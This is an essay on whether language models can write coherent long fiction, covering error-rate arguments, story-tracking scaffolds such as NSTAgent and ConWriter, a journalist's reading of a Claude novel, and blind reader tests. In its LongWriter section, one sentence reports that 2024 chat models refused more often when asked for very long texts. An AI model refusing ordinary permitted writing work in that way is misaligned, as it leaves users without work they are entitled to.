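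The formula also assumes that errors are unrecoverable. That suits a mathematical proof, where a false step invalidates whatever depends on it. In fiction, a sentence that gives Dorian the wrong eyes is a blemish, and the story can go on as before. GPT-2's story about the hired dog, by contrast, never recovered from its odd words. Human novelists also have some chance of error on every page, so their probability of writing a flawless book falls exponentially with length too. The argument is fatal to language models only if an error ruins everything after it.

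Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text can return to the right track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, the long-run proportion of time it spends on track is:

r / (e + r)

With e at 0.1% and r at 1%, this is 91% however long the text becomes. In LeCun's case, r = 0 and it falls to zero. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A scaffold can also allow recovery by sending a chapter back for revision. A model that writes straight through can't delete a sentence, but it can recover by returning to the original fact or inventing a reason for the change.

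### Extrapolating to 80,000 words

At a steady error rate, the expected number of errors in a book grows in proportion to its length, while the chance of no errors shrinks exponentially. The roughly linear growth that Li and colleagues found therefore doesn't contradict LeCun's formula. At GPT-5's CED of 0.113, an 80,000-word book would have about 0.9 errors on average and a 40% chance of having none. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.520, it would average about 4.2 errors and have a less than 2% chance of having none.

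These figures extrapolate to a book nearly nine times as long as the stories either model wrote, and they rely on a checker that makes mistakes. Correcting for the planted errors it missed and the false ones it reported lowers GPT-5's chance of a flawless book to about 23%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself has called a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). In ConStory-Bench, stories with factual errors were somewhat more likely to have errors of characterisation. If errors cluster in this way, more books would be flawless than the formula predicts, and the others would have more errors.

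The largest uncertainty is whether the rate of contradictions stays steady as a story gets longer. Each new sentence can conflict with anything before it, so the number of pairs that could conflict grows with the square of the length. If contradictions grew in the same way, GPT-5 would make about seven in 80,000 words, and its chance of making none would be about one in a thousand. Contradictions grew almost linearly within these stories, which is evidence against that, but the stories only ran to about 10,000 words and the pattern may not hold for a whole novel.

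## Writing 100,000 words with a running record of the story: NSTAgent (2026)

Testing whether contradictions become more frequent over a whole novel requires models that can write one. Wan and Chen, of Tsinghua University, built a scaffold for this called NSTAgent (Narrative State Tracking Agent). A language model writes the book chapter by chapter and keeps a structured record of the characters, the events so far and the plot threads still unresolved. The longest books run to about 100,000 words, ten times the length of the stories in ConStory-Bench.

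### Why one call rarely yields a novel

In 2024, chat models stopped at about 2,000 words, however many a user requested. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with requests for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire, and none wrote much more than 2,000. Requests for more than 10,000 words produced shorter answers on average, because the models refused more often.

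The models' answers were short because of the examples used in post-training, not because language models cannot plan. Bai and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model three times on a collection of chat answers, each time leaving out those longer than a set limit of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Pretraining had included much longer texts, but only 0.1% of the full collection of answers ran past 2,000 words. When the researchers added 6,000 long answers, the model could write more than 10,000 words in one go.

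Length is still a problem in 2026, though a smaller one. Wan and Chen asked two recent models to write 10,000-word stories in a single call and accepted anything within 20% of that length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, succeeded on 21% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. These figures partly reflect a limit of 32,768 tokens per call, including reasoning tokens. A 100,000-word novel needs about 140,000 tokens, so no model could have written one in a single call under that limit.

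### Earlier planners: Re3 and DOC

Researchers had been dividing story writing into smaller jobs well before NSTAgent. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) built a scaffold around GPT-3 that imitates how people write. The scaffold first has the model produce a setting, up to three characters and an outline. For each passage, it then assembles a prompt from the relevant character descriptions, the outline, a summary of recent events and the full text of the last passage. Other programs in the scaffold choose the best of several continuations and edit it.

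Re3's editing step used an early form of running record. Checking every statement in a story against every other would raise many false alarms, so Re3 kept a short list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and checked new passages only against that list. Its stories were 2,000 to 2,500 words long. Human raters judged 60% of them to have a coherent plot, compared with 46% of stories that GPT-3 wrote from only the premise and the most recent text.

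DOC, which the same four researchers released in 2023, used a more detailed outline. But an outline written in advance cannot include details the model invents while writing. If the model gives the carpenter a limp in chapter 3, the outline won't record it, and the model may have him running in chapter 12.

### How NSTAgent writes a chapter

Wan and Chen's system keeps the outline and adds a record of whatever the outline leaves out. The record at the end of chapter t has three parts:

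- C(t) has an entry for each character, giving the character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- P(t) lists past events that may matter later and are not already in the outline.
- F(t) lists promises that later chapters must keep, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question.

The system writes a book in these steps:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words and expands it, by way of a synopsis and acts for longer books, into a list of chapters with a description and a target length for each. A 100,000-word book has about 40. The program then freezes this outline.
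2. At the start of each chapter, the program gives the model the original request, the whole outline and the current record, but none of the earlier prose.
3. The model may reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five keyword searches, each of which returns at most eight short extracts.
4. The model writes the chapter. The program counts the words and returns the draft if it is more than 20% too long or too short.
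5. The model may correct up to three passages, in this chapter or an earlier one, to remove contradictions.
6. The model submits its changes to the record, and the program applies them all at once.

The update rule for step 6 is:

C(t) = C(t−1) ◁ changed characters

P(t) = P(t−1) ∪ new events

F(t) = (F(t−1) ∪ new promises) \ kept promises

The sign ◁ replaces a character's old entry with the new one, ∪ adds entries, and \ removes them. Each character therefore has one current description, events accumulate, and a promise stays on the list until the model marks it as kept.

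Take the widow who hides a key in a clock. Suppose the outline says only that Agnes shuts up her late husband's study in chapter 1 and that her son Tom opens the desk in chapter 2. While writing chapter 1, the model invents the detail that she locks the desk and drops the key into the case of the hall clock. The record then changes like this:

| Part of the record | After chapter 1 | After chapter 2 |
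|---|---|---|
| Characters | Agnes: at home, wants to keep Tom out of the desk, knows where the key is | Agnes: at home, knows that Tom has opened the desk. Tom: in the study, has the key and his father's letters |
| Past events | Agnes hid the desk key in the hall clock | The same, plus: the clock had stopped because the key jammed it |
| Promises | Tom must find the key in the clock | None |

When the model starts chapter 2, it cannot see the scene with the clock, but it can read in the record where the key is. It can also search for "clock" and get the original sentences. It writes that Tom notices the clock has stopped and looks inside. The model then marks the promise as kept. In a real book, the gap could be 20 chapters, and the entry would still be unchanged.

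A rolling summary is less dependable over that length, because the model rewrites all of it after every chapter. In one of Wan and Chen's 100,000-word books, written with such a summary, Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961. The summary later gives it as "approximately 1963", and near the end her date of birth is 6 February 1963. The year matters to the plot, which concerns a videotape that affects only people born after a certain date. In NSTAgent's version of the book, each later entry for Dr Vale repeats the year she first gives, 1969.

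The record also preserves mistakes. In the first chapter of a horror story, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism. Four chapters later the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, calls him Bishop Haldane. The wrong name goes into the record, and the name Armitage never appears again. NSTAgent has no step that checks a new entry against the earlier text. The model could have searched for the bishop's name, but it hardly ever ran a search.

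### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen took 100 requests from ConStory-Bench and had both models write a story for each at 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 words. They used 50 of the requests for 100,000-word books. The main baseline kept a rolling summary and used the same outlines.

Longer books also required a different way of judging. In an early trial, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions in the average 20,000-word story and 9.3 in the average 100,000-word one, which suggested that it was overlooking many in the longer texts. The researchers therefore had it report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, with the whole of the preceding story as evidence. The table gives the instance CED, which counts every contradiction reported:

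| Target length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.171 | 6.392 | 6.653 | 6.826 |
| 20,000 | 10.917 | 8.350 | 8.972 | 7.698 |
| 50,000 | 11.458 | 8.906 | 9.095 | 7.695 |
| 100,000 | 11.820 | 7.239 | 9.369 | 7.218 |

At 100,000 words, NSTAgent reduced contradictions by 39% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 23% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The first result is solid, but the second is less so because the more cautious count of error subtypes gives a difference too small to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At 10,000 words, the record made no difference with GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because a summary can hold everything important in a story that short.

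The table is also good evidence against runaway growth in contradictions as a book gets longer, with or without the record. The average sentence in a 10,000-word story has 5,000 words before it that it could contradict, while the average sentence in the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word book has 95,000. If contradictions grew in proportion to the number of pairs of sentences, the rate in those last chapters would be about 19 times as high. With NSTAgent it was 13% higher for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6% higher for GPT-5.6 Luna, and even with the rolling summary it rose by only 29% and 41%.

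It does depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detecting conflicts with passages far back in the book. Wan and Chen tested this by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements into finished stories, with the two statements in some pairs about 100,000 words apart. The judge put 119 of the pairs in the right category. But these contradictions were easy to spot, so it may still miss subtler ones over long distances. It also flagged 6 of 24 harmless pairs as the kind of contradiction under test, and it often filed a single contradiction under several types.

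If the rate in the last chapters held throughout, the judge would report nearly 80 contradictions in an average DeepSeek-V4-Flash book and nearly 70 in one by GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these would be false alarms or duplicates, so the judge would have found fewer real errors than that, but a reader would probably still come across many.

The result for abandoned plot elements is the most disappointing, since the list of promises exists to prevent them. The judge checked whole books and found about two abandoned elements per book for GPT-5.6 Luna, whether it used NSTAgent or the rolling summary. The list seems to have helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash a little. This measure is the closest in the study to narrative structure, and it barely changed, so NSTAgent's improvement is mainly in consistency.

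The same judge gave both methods about 9 out of 10 for literary quality at every length. No human read the books for the study, so nobody knows whether these marks mean the books are enjoyable. The judge is also from the same model family as one of the writers, and models can favour text from their own family. This should have little effect on the comparison between methods, because the same model wrote both sets of books, and NSTAgent also did better at 100,000 words with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the judge.

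### Which parts help, and what a book costs

Wan and Chen removed parts of the system and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write the 20,000-word stories again:

| Version | Instance CED | Rereadings and searches per story |
|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.350 | 31.4 |
| Without the record | 9.400 | 52.9 |
| Without rereading, searching or correcting | 9.786 | – |
| Rolling summary | 10.917 | – |

Without the record, the model looked back much more often but still made more errors, particularly in timelines and abandoned plot elements. It did slightly worse than that when it had the record but couldn't look back. Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the record because the version with only the record still beats the rolling summary, but the version with only the earlier text does too. Their better argument is that GPT-5.6 Luna improved even though it seldom searched. Which of the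 two matters more may also change at 100,000 words, where the researchers did not repeat this test.

The paper doesn't compare NSTAgent with the obvious alternative of giving the model every earlier chapter in full before it writes the next. This is possible because a 100,000-word novel fits inside current context windows, and Bai and colleagues' own scaffold, AgentWrite, did it in 2024 for texts of up to 20,000 words. Sending all the earlier chapters once for each of 40 chapters would take about 2.7 million tokens of input. NSTAgent used 7.5 million because it sends the outline and the record again at every step. Sending the full text would use more tokens than NSTAgent for much longer books, but nobody has shown that the record works better than the full text for a book of ordinary length.

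An average 100,000-word book by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 at off-peak prices, slightly less than one written with the rolling summary. Without the provider's discount for repeated input, it would have cost $2.28. The model generated about 950,000 tokens per book, roughly six for every one in the finished text. The others were used for reasoning, rejected drafts and maintaining the record. The scaffold therefore also gives the model much more computation per page than a single call would.

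### ConWriter, and how much the judge matters

*ConWriter*, published in August 2026, describes a scaffold that addresses the weakness that led to the bishop's change of name. Before each scene, the scaffold lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. It checks the draft against this list and its record of the story, has the model rewrite only the sentences at fault, and adds the scene to the record only once it has passed. It also stores fixed facts, such as the rules of the story's world, separately from those that change.

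The tests covered 20 requests at each of three lengths, with o4-mini as the judge. In stories of at least 12,000 words, ConWriter halved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's CED from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 errors across all 20 stories to about 8. For GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, CED fell from 0.079 to 0.032, which is a drop from two errors to one. CED fell for all three models tested at that length, but the samples are too small for the percentages to be very informative. The checking also takes much more computation. In a sample of five stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about eight times as many tokens with ConWriter as without it.

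GPT-5 could use the system to write 3,000-word stories, but on longer ones the repeated corrections led it to leave errors in place or miss the required length, and the researchers could not get reliable results. A scaffold designed around one model's weaknesses can hinder another. This may also partly explain why all five scaffolds in the MUSE study produced more contradictions than a plain request.

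The two studies tested the same model without a scaffold and got very different scores. *ConWriter* reports a CED of 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, whereas Wan and Chen report 6.2 at 10,000 words on the more cautious count and 9.3 on the full one. Some of the gap comes from the choice of requests. For the type Wan and Chen used, with only a minimal set-up, *ConWriter* reports 1.32, though this is based on five stories.

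Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the judge and its instructions. Li and colleagues found that o4-mini caught 55% of planted errors, so the errors it missed would explain less than a doubling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may raise more false alarms, or natural errors may be harder for o4-mini to find than planted ones. The wording of the instructions also affects the count. Wan and Chen instructed the judge to report only what came after a marker in the text. In some 10,000-word stories, the number of alerts nearly tripled when they placed the marker so that every chapter came after it, compared with leaving it out.

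So the figure of about 7 for NSTAgent's novels cannot be compared with GPT-5's 0.113 in ConStory-Bench. A change of judge could account for much of the apparent 60-fold difference in contradictions per page. The estimate that GPT-5 would make about 0.9 errors in an 80,000-word book is equally uncertain, since a stricter judge might find several times as many. Comparing methods under one judge is much safer, because the judge's tendencies affect the scores of both methods.

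### Whether a scaffold changes what the model can do

Critics who think that text prediction has a ceiling can accept all these results and still say that the model did not write the novels by itself. One version of this objection concerns architecture. But NSTAgent leaves the network unchanged, and every sentence, outline and entry in the record comes from next-token prediction. The broad reading of premise 4 covers anything that writes one token after another, so on that reading NSTAgent is the same kind of system as a plain language model.

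On the narrow reading it is not, and the distinction is reasonable because a system that can write to a file and search it is not limited by its context window. In the theory of computation, adding unlimited storage to a machine with a fixed memory changes what it can compute. But a 100,000-word novel fits inside the window, so at this length the file is a convenience and the theoretical difference hardly matters.

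In NSTAgent, the model decides what happens in each chapter, which details are worth recording and whether a promise has been kept. The scaffold is a program that counts words, stores entries and matches keywords, none of which requires understanding the story. This division of labour is hard to reconcile with a second version of the objection, that the understanding or planning comes from the scaffold.

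The results also depend heavily on the model, since a scaffold can evidently help a model use its ability to follow a story but can't give it that ability. Wan and Chen ran the same scaffold on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Its 10,000-word stories had an instance CED of 15.6 and scored 4.8 out of 10 for quality. GPT-5.6 Luna, with a single call and no scaffold, had an instance CED of 8.0 and scored 9.2 for quality. The comparison is rough because the small model wrote from its own outlines and for only 20 requests, but the gap is large. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022, when replacing the largest GPT-3 with a 13-billion-parameter version made Re3's stories noticeably less coherent.

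The scaffold does supply a method. Wan and Chen chose the three parts of the record, partly on the basis of literary theory about how narratives raise expectations and then satisfy them. The model did not have to discover that a novelist should keep track of expectations not yet satisfied. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, this counts against the model, because some of its skill comes from knowledge that the developers built in for one task. Somebody would have to design a different scaffold for the same model to handle a long legal case. The novels are therefore better evidence against a fixed ceiling on coherent fiction than for a general ability to take on unfamiliar projects.

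Relying on notes may not disqualify the result, since novelists keep notebooks, timelines and drafts, and nobody thinks less of their ability for it. But a novelist who loses the notebook still remembers most of the plot, while the model begins every chapter with only what the program gives it. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably regard NSTAgent's record, like a long context window, as a workaround for missing long-term memory. Such a workaround can be enough to finish a novel without fixing the underlying weakness for other kinds of work.

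Training can also teach a model to do work that previously needed a scaffold. Bai and colleagues produced their 6,000 long training answers with GPT-4o inside AgentWrite, which planned each text and had GPT-4o write it in sections. After training on these answers, the 9-billion-parameter model could write long texts in a single pass, without a scaffold. A model may be able to learn record-keeping in a similar way. When Wan and Chen used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B inside NSTAgent, its instance CED fell from 15.6 to 12.1, though this was a single run with 20 test requests, and the model still used the scaffold. A more direct test would be to give a model a request for a novel and an empty folder, and let it decide what to write down.

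## The Ghost in the Machine, a Claude novel read by a journalist (2026)

No people read NSTAgent's novels in Wan and Chen's study. In August 2026 David Corn, a journalist at the American magazine *Mother Jones*, described reading a shorter novel written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had asked for it after talking with a fellow author in a bar about whether chatbots would replace them. He wanted to know whether AI could write books that, without being masterpieces, some readers would welcome and perhaps pay for.

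### From seven sentences to 41 chapters

Corn's seven-sentence prompt described a writer with five rejected novels who has a chatbot write one and sells it to a publisher without saying that a chatbot wrote it. The novel becomes a bestseller, the truth comes out and causes a controversy, and the writer's book about the experience becomes a bestseller too. The prompt gave no names, setting, style or length.

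A few minutes later Claude returned what it called a fifteen-chapter novel, *The Ghost in the Machine*. It had 6,000 words, or about 400 per chapter. When Corn pointed out that this was much too short, Claude agreed that a proper novel would have 70,000 to 90,000 words and offered to expand it. The second version took several more minutes and had, by Claude's count, about 48,000 words in 41 chapters. Claude compared that to the length of *The Great Gatsby*, and Corn decided it was good enough.

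The model could evidently state how long a novel should be, yet it first wrote less than a tenth of that length. Its post-training examples may have caused this, as they did in the models Bai and colleagues trained. Still, 48,000 words from two short requests is far more than chat models would write in 2024. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model. Libero's *IA rimpiazzerà gli scrittori?*, an Italian report on the experiment, notes that nobody knows which version of Claude Corn used. Chatbots can also plan and write files in several steps before they reply, so the book may not have been written in a single pass.

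### The plot, and what Claude added to it

The hero is Ethan Moss, a 41-year-old failed novelist who lives in Queens, New York. He is divorced and has a nine-year-old daughter, Sophie, and a cat called Bellow. His best friend has just had a hit with *The Sauce*, a novel about a disputed ragu recipe and the Calabrian Mafia. Claude also invented titles for all five of Ethan's rejected books, one of which is a satire about a man who fakes his death to escape his debts.

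In Corn's prompt the chatbot writes the hero's novel, but in Claude's version Ethan dismisses the idea as cheating, then takes the chatbot on as a collaborator. He writes in the mornings, and in the afternoons he has the chatbot draft alternative scenes and suggest ways to structure the book. His novel is about a man who discovers that his dead father had a second family in another city. The chatbot suggests that the son really wants to know why his father chose the other family, and Ethan builds the book around that question. He considers the result, *The Other Side of the Door*, the best thing he has written. He later confesses to a data journalist. In Claude's summary of the short version, Sophie suggests that he write about what happened, and he writes this second book entirely by hand.

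Corn called the change an interesting choice. It makes Ethan harder to judge, because taking ideas from a chatbot is a lesser offence than submitting its text under your own name. A stricter reader could say the novel didn't follow the prompt, in which the scandal is that a machine wrote the book.

The early chapters also set up the chatbot's contribution. A publisher turns down Ethan's fifth novel for its lack of "emotional specificity", and he remembers a writing teacher telling him that he lacked "the emotional necessity". The chatbot then supplies what both found missing, a reason for the son to care. Narrative structure depends on such links, and Corn's prompt did not ask for one. But the same passages are repetitive. Ethan asks the chatbot for the "emotional engine" of his story, a phrase Claude also used when explaining Sophie's role to Corn.

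### Corn's verdict, level by level

Corn concluded that the novel "isn't so bad". According to Libero, he found the plot predictable overall but tense enough to keep a reader going, with some real twists. He thought the confession scene had emotional depth and deserved more space. His main complaint was that the book reads like a draft. The chapters are too short, and the compressed action leaves little room for dialogue or secondary characters. There are also so many similes that they distract from the story.

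Most of these faults come from a lack of space. The chapters average about 1,170 words, or four paperback pages, less than half the length of a chapter in NSTAgent's longest books. The predictability is partly due to Corn's prompt, which gave away the plot, but the similes are Claude's own. Libero reports no complaints that the story stops making sense.

That is the clearest difference from *1 the Road*, but the two books differ at each of the four levels:

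- **Fluency.** Nothing Corn quotes resembles the "military apple" of the earlier book. The wording is competent and sometimes bland.
- **Consistency.** Claude's novel, unlike *1 the Road*, is full of ages, jobs, titles and family ties that a later chapter could get wrong. Libero mentions no such errors, but a person reading for the story will miss many. At the rate Li and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a book of this length would have two or three contradictions. At the rate that Wan and Chen's much stricter judge reported for NSTAgent's longest books, it would have about 35.
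- **Narrative structure.** In the earlier book, only the road connected one sentence to the next. Here failure drives Ethan to the chatbot, the chatbot brings him success, and exposure leads to a second book. Corn supplied that chain of events, but Claude had to invent scenes that carried it through 41 chapters.
- **Literary quality.** Merchant found some striking lines in *1 the Road*. Corn found a decent story that made him think about creativity but did not dazzle him. A reader could reasonably prefer the stranger book.

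We can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from scale, because the two systems differ in network design, training text and post-training as well as in size.

### What one reader and one book can establish

A single coherent novel refutes the claim that language models cannot write one, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed. If only one Claude novel in 20 were as readable as this one, Corn would still have had a 5% chance of getting such a novel on the first attempt.

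People who see more machine-written books have a lower opinion of them. Bransford (2026), in *If you think AI can write your book*, reports that literary agents, journals and freelance editors are struggling with the volume of poor machine-written work. He edits books and thinks AI can have interesting ideas, but says it "is not good at writing a book". This is an opinion about the work people choose to submit, which may be worse than what a careful user could get. Still, it is a reason not to treat Corn's novel as typical.

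Corn also knew that a machine had written the book, which could have made him look harder for faults or lowered his expectations. "Isn't so bad" suggests he expected worse. Blind comparisons avoid this problem, but they mostly use short excerpts. The subject may also have helped, since a political journalist worried about chatbots is unusually receptive to a novel about a writer and a chatbot. He might have had less patience with *The Sauce*.

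### Readers' ratings of ten machine-written books

Several readers have rated books of about the same length. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models write 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, to test methods of identifying which model wrote a text. Each model wrote an outline, then wrote the book one segment at a time, given the outline, the previous segment and a running summary, with passages from real books as examples. The books cost about $530 in total, or $1.63 each. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

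Ten volunteers from the researchers' university rated ten of the books, one per model. They did not read them in full. For each book they got five passages, answered five questions about each passage and then answered five more about the book as a whole, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Only four of the ten books were labelled as fiction, so the table gives their averages separately, along with the scores for Claude's book, which was one of the four:

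| Measure | All ten books | Four fiction books | Claude Sonnet 4.5's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of single passages | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Coherence of the whole book | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Engagement, whole book | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| How surprising the ending was | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The books seem to have made sense to these readers, but the endings impressed them less. All ten books scored lower for coherence as a whole than in their passages. This may be because models write good pages and weaker books, but the method could also explain it. Readers would also find gaps between five excerpts from a Dickens novel, and the volunteers rated no human books for comparison.

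Shetty and colleagues caution that differences between readers, genres and models could have affected these scores, and say they mainly wanted some assurance that the texts were reasonable. Agreement between the readers was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers add that 70% of ratings were within a point of each other, but two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be that close 78% of the time. The whole-book scores are also all whole or half numbers, which suggests that no more than two people rated each book. A half-point difference between two models therefore means very little.

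The ratings add modestly to Corn's evidence. A few more readers looked at parts of a few more books and did not find them incoherent. Nobody in the study could have noticed if a promise made in chapter 2 had been forgotten by chapter 30.

### Machine-written novels on sale

Books on the open market would be useful evidence of what models write if we knew which ones a model had written. In 2026 publishers pulled or cancelled several books over suspicions of AI use, including a horror novel in March (Mind Matters, 2026). *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) describes how a bestselling novel lost its place on a French prize shortlist after a similar accusation, which its author denied. Even if a model's involvement were confirmed, we still wouldn't know how many of the sentences it wrote.

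A South African writer who uses the pen name Coral Hart is more informative because she describes her method openly. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months*, an AFP report from October 2026, says she has produced 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. She decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then generates the book with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other models. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, calculates that she averages one book every 1.75 days. At that speed she can hardly be rewriting much by hand, so the models probably write nearly all the prose.

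Hart says the first drafts are generally not good. Models then edit each draft for flat middles, incomplete character arcs, dropped plot threads and people whose eyes have changed colour. A human proofreader does some rewriting at the end. The editing list means that errors of both consistency and structure are common enough in her drafts to need a routine check, but by her account models can repair most of them when asked. This makes Corn's complaint that his novel read like a draft less damning, because he never asked Claude to revise it after the expansion.

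She also scorns the kind of request Corn made. She told AFP that simply asking ChatGPT or Claude to write a book will produce trash, because the model has nothing to work with. Corn's prompt did at least contain a complete plot. Her own experience suggests that models have improved quickly. When she started, they could write only a paragraph at a time, with two or three prompts for each, and now she can draft a whole book in one sequence.

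The sales figures need more caution. Hart estimates that she has sold over a million copies and earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*, an iAfrica article, points out that nobody has independently verified her numbers and that earlier in the year the *New York Times* reported sales of about 50,000 copies across more than 200 novels. That is around 250 copies per title, compared with about 2,700 on Hart's latest figures. Such a steep rise within months is possible, but Hart has a reason to advertise success because she trains other authors in her method and is about to launch software for them.

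Even by the lower figure, tens of thousands of people have bought these books. Hart mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it, so curiosity about machine writing probably explains few of the sales. Customers pay before they read, but they can return an incoherent book, and Hart argues that they do return bad ones. If her sales are roughly what she says, most of her novels must be coherent enough for readers of popular romance. This is evidence against premise 2 of the argument from machine-written novels, which claims that such books are incoherent. It is weaker evidence against premise 3, which blames a lack of understanding or planning, because Hart plans every chapter herself and works largely in a genre whose readers already know how the story should end.

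## Blind tests of machine prose, and why machine stories resemble one another

David Corn knew that a chatbot had written the novel he was reading, whereas readers in a blind test compare a machine's passage with a person's without knowing which is which. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran such a test with writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. These writers disliked what chatbots wrote from a prompt, but they preferred a model's passages to their colleagues' once the researchers had trained it on the books of the author it was imitating. Training did not change the network's size, so the reversal came from the extra training itself.

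### Trained writers against chatbots

The 28 writers came from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which train many American novelists. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each set of instructions contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. Three chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same instructions.

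For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrower collection of text. They bought each author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and a separate copy of the model for each author learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The researchers excluded from the training text the passages that the writers and models would have to imitate.

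The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one machine-written, but never their own work. So did 516 college graduates whom the researchers recruited online. Readers said which passage was better written or, with the author's original in front of them, which came closer to the author's style. An odds ratio above 1 favours the machine:

| Machine text | Readers | Closer to the style: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) | Better written: odds ratio (share choosing the machine) |
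|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted chatbots | MFA writers | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompted chatbots | Graduates | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | MFA writers | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Graduates | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. A ratio of 8.16 does not mean that readers chose the machine eight times as often. It compares the odds of choosing the machine's passage with the odds of choosing the human one, so if a share p of readers chose the machine:

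odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

A share of 74% gives (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.1. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted chatbots are calculated by inverting the formula.

On quality, the MFA writers chose the prompted chatbots about a quarter of the time, while the graduates chose them 57% of the time. But the graduates' agreement with one another on quality was only 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 among the MFA writers, so the 57% is a small average preference among people with very different tastes.

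The results for the fine-tuned model rest on only 30 machine-written passages, one per author. Each was compared with three human passages and received 72 judgements of quality, so one lucky passage would affect many judgements. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because judges preferred the machine's passage in most quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. The comparison was also uneven, because the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published, whereas the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. The writers were also imitating someone else, and might have done better with their own stories.

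### Why fine-tuning changed the verdict

Fine-tuning removed most of the features that mark prose as machine-written. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more machine-like Pangram rated a text, the less the MFA writers liked it. The graduates did not share this dislike, which probably explains why the two groups disagreed about the chatbots.

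Clichés were part of what bothered the MFA writers. Cliché density accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's score and their preferences, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Together, the three features of style that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured accounted for about 25% of the link, so most of what these readers disliked remains unidentified.

The fine-tuning was ordinary next-token prediction on passages from novels and essays. Models trained on authors who had published a lot showed no advantage over models trained on authors who had published little. GPT-4o had probably learned many styles in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it use one of them instead of its usual chatbot manner. If it had been learning to write good prose from these books, more pages should have helped.

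### What 450 words leave out

A passage of 450 words is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. Readers can judge its voice and its choice of detail, but they can't tell whether its author could write an ending that follows from the beginning. The instructions also specified what should happen in the scene, so neither the writers nor the models had to make one up, and a model could win every such comparison without being able to plot a short story.

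Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because they thought models could not yet sustain a long narrative without help. They also argue that an excerpt isolates the voice a writer has to keep up throughout a book. That is reasonable, but an excerpt doesn't show whether a model can sustain a narrative. Their cost comparison has the same limit. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a book.

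A reader who sees one passage from each model also has no chance to notice that the next one would be much the same.

### The same events in many stories

In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man who is late for a train asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and had it write 100 continuations. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in another 18. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16. Any one of these continuations would seem natural, if dull, but none resembles Kafka's.

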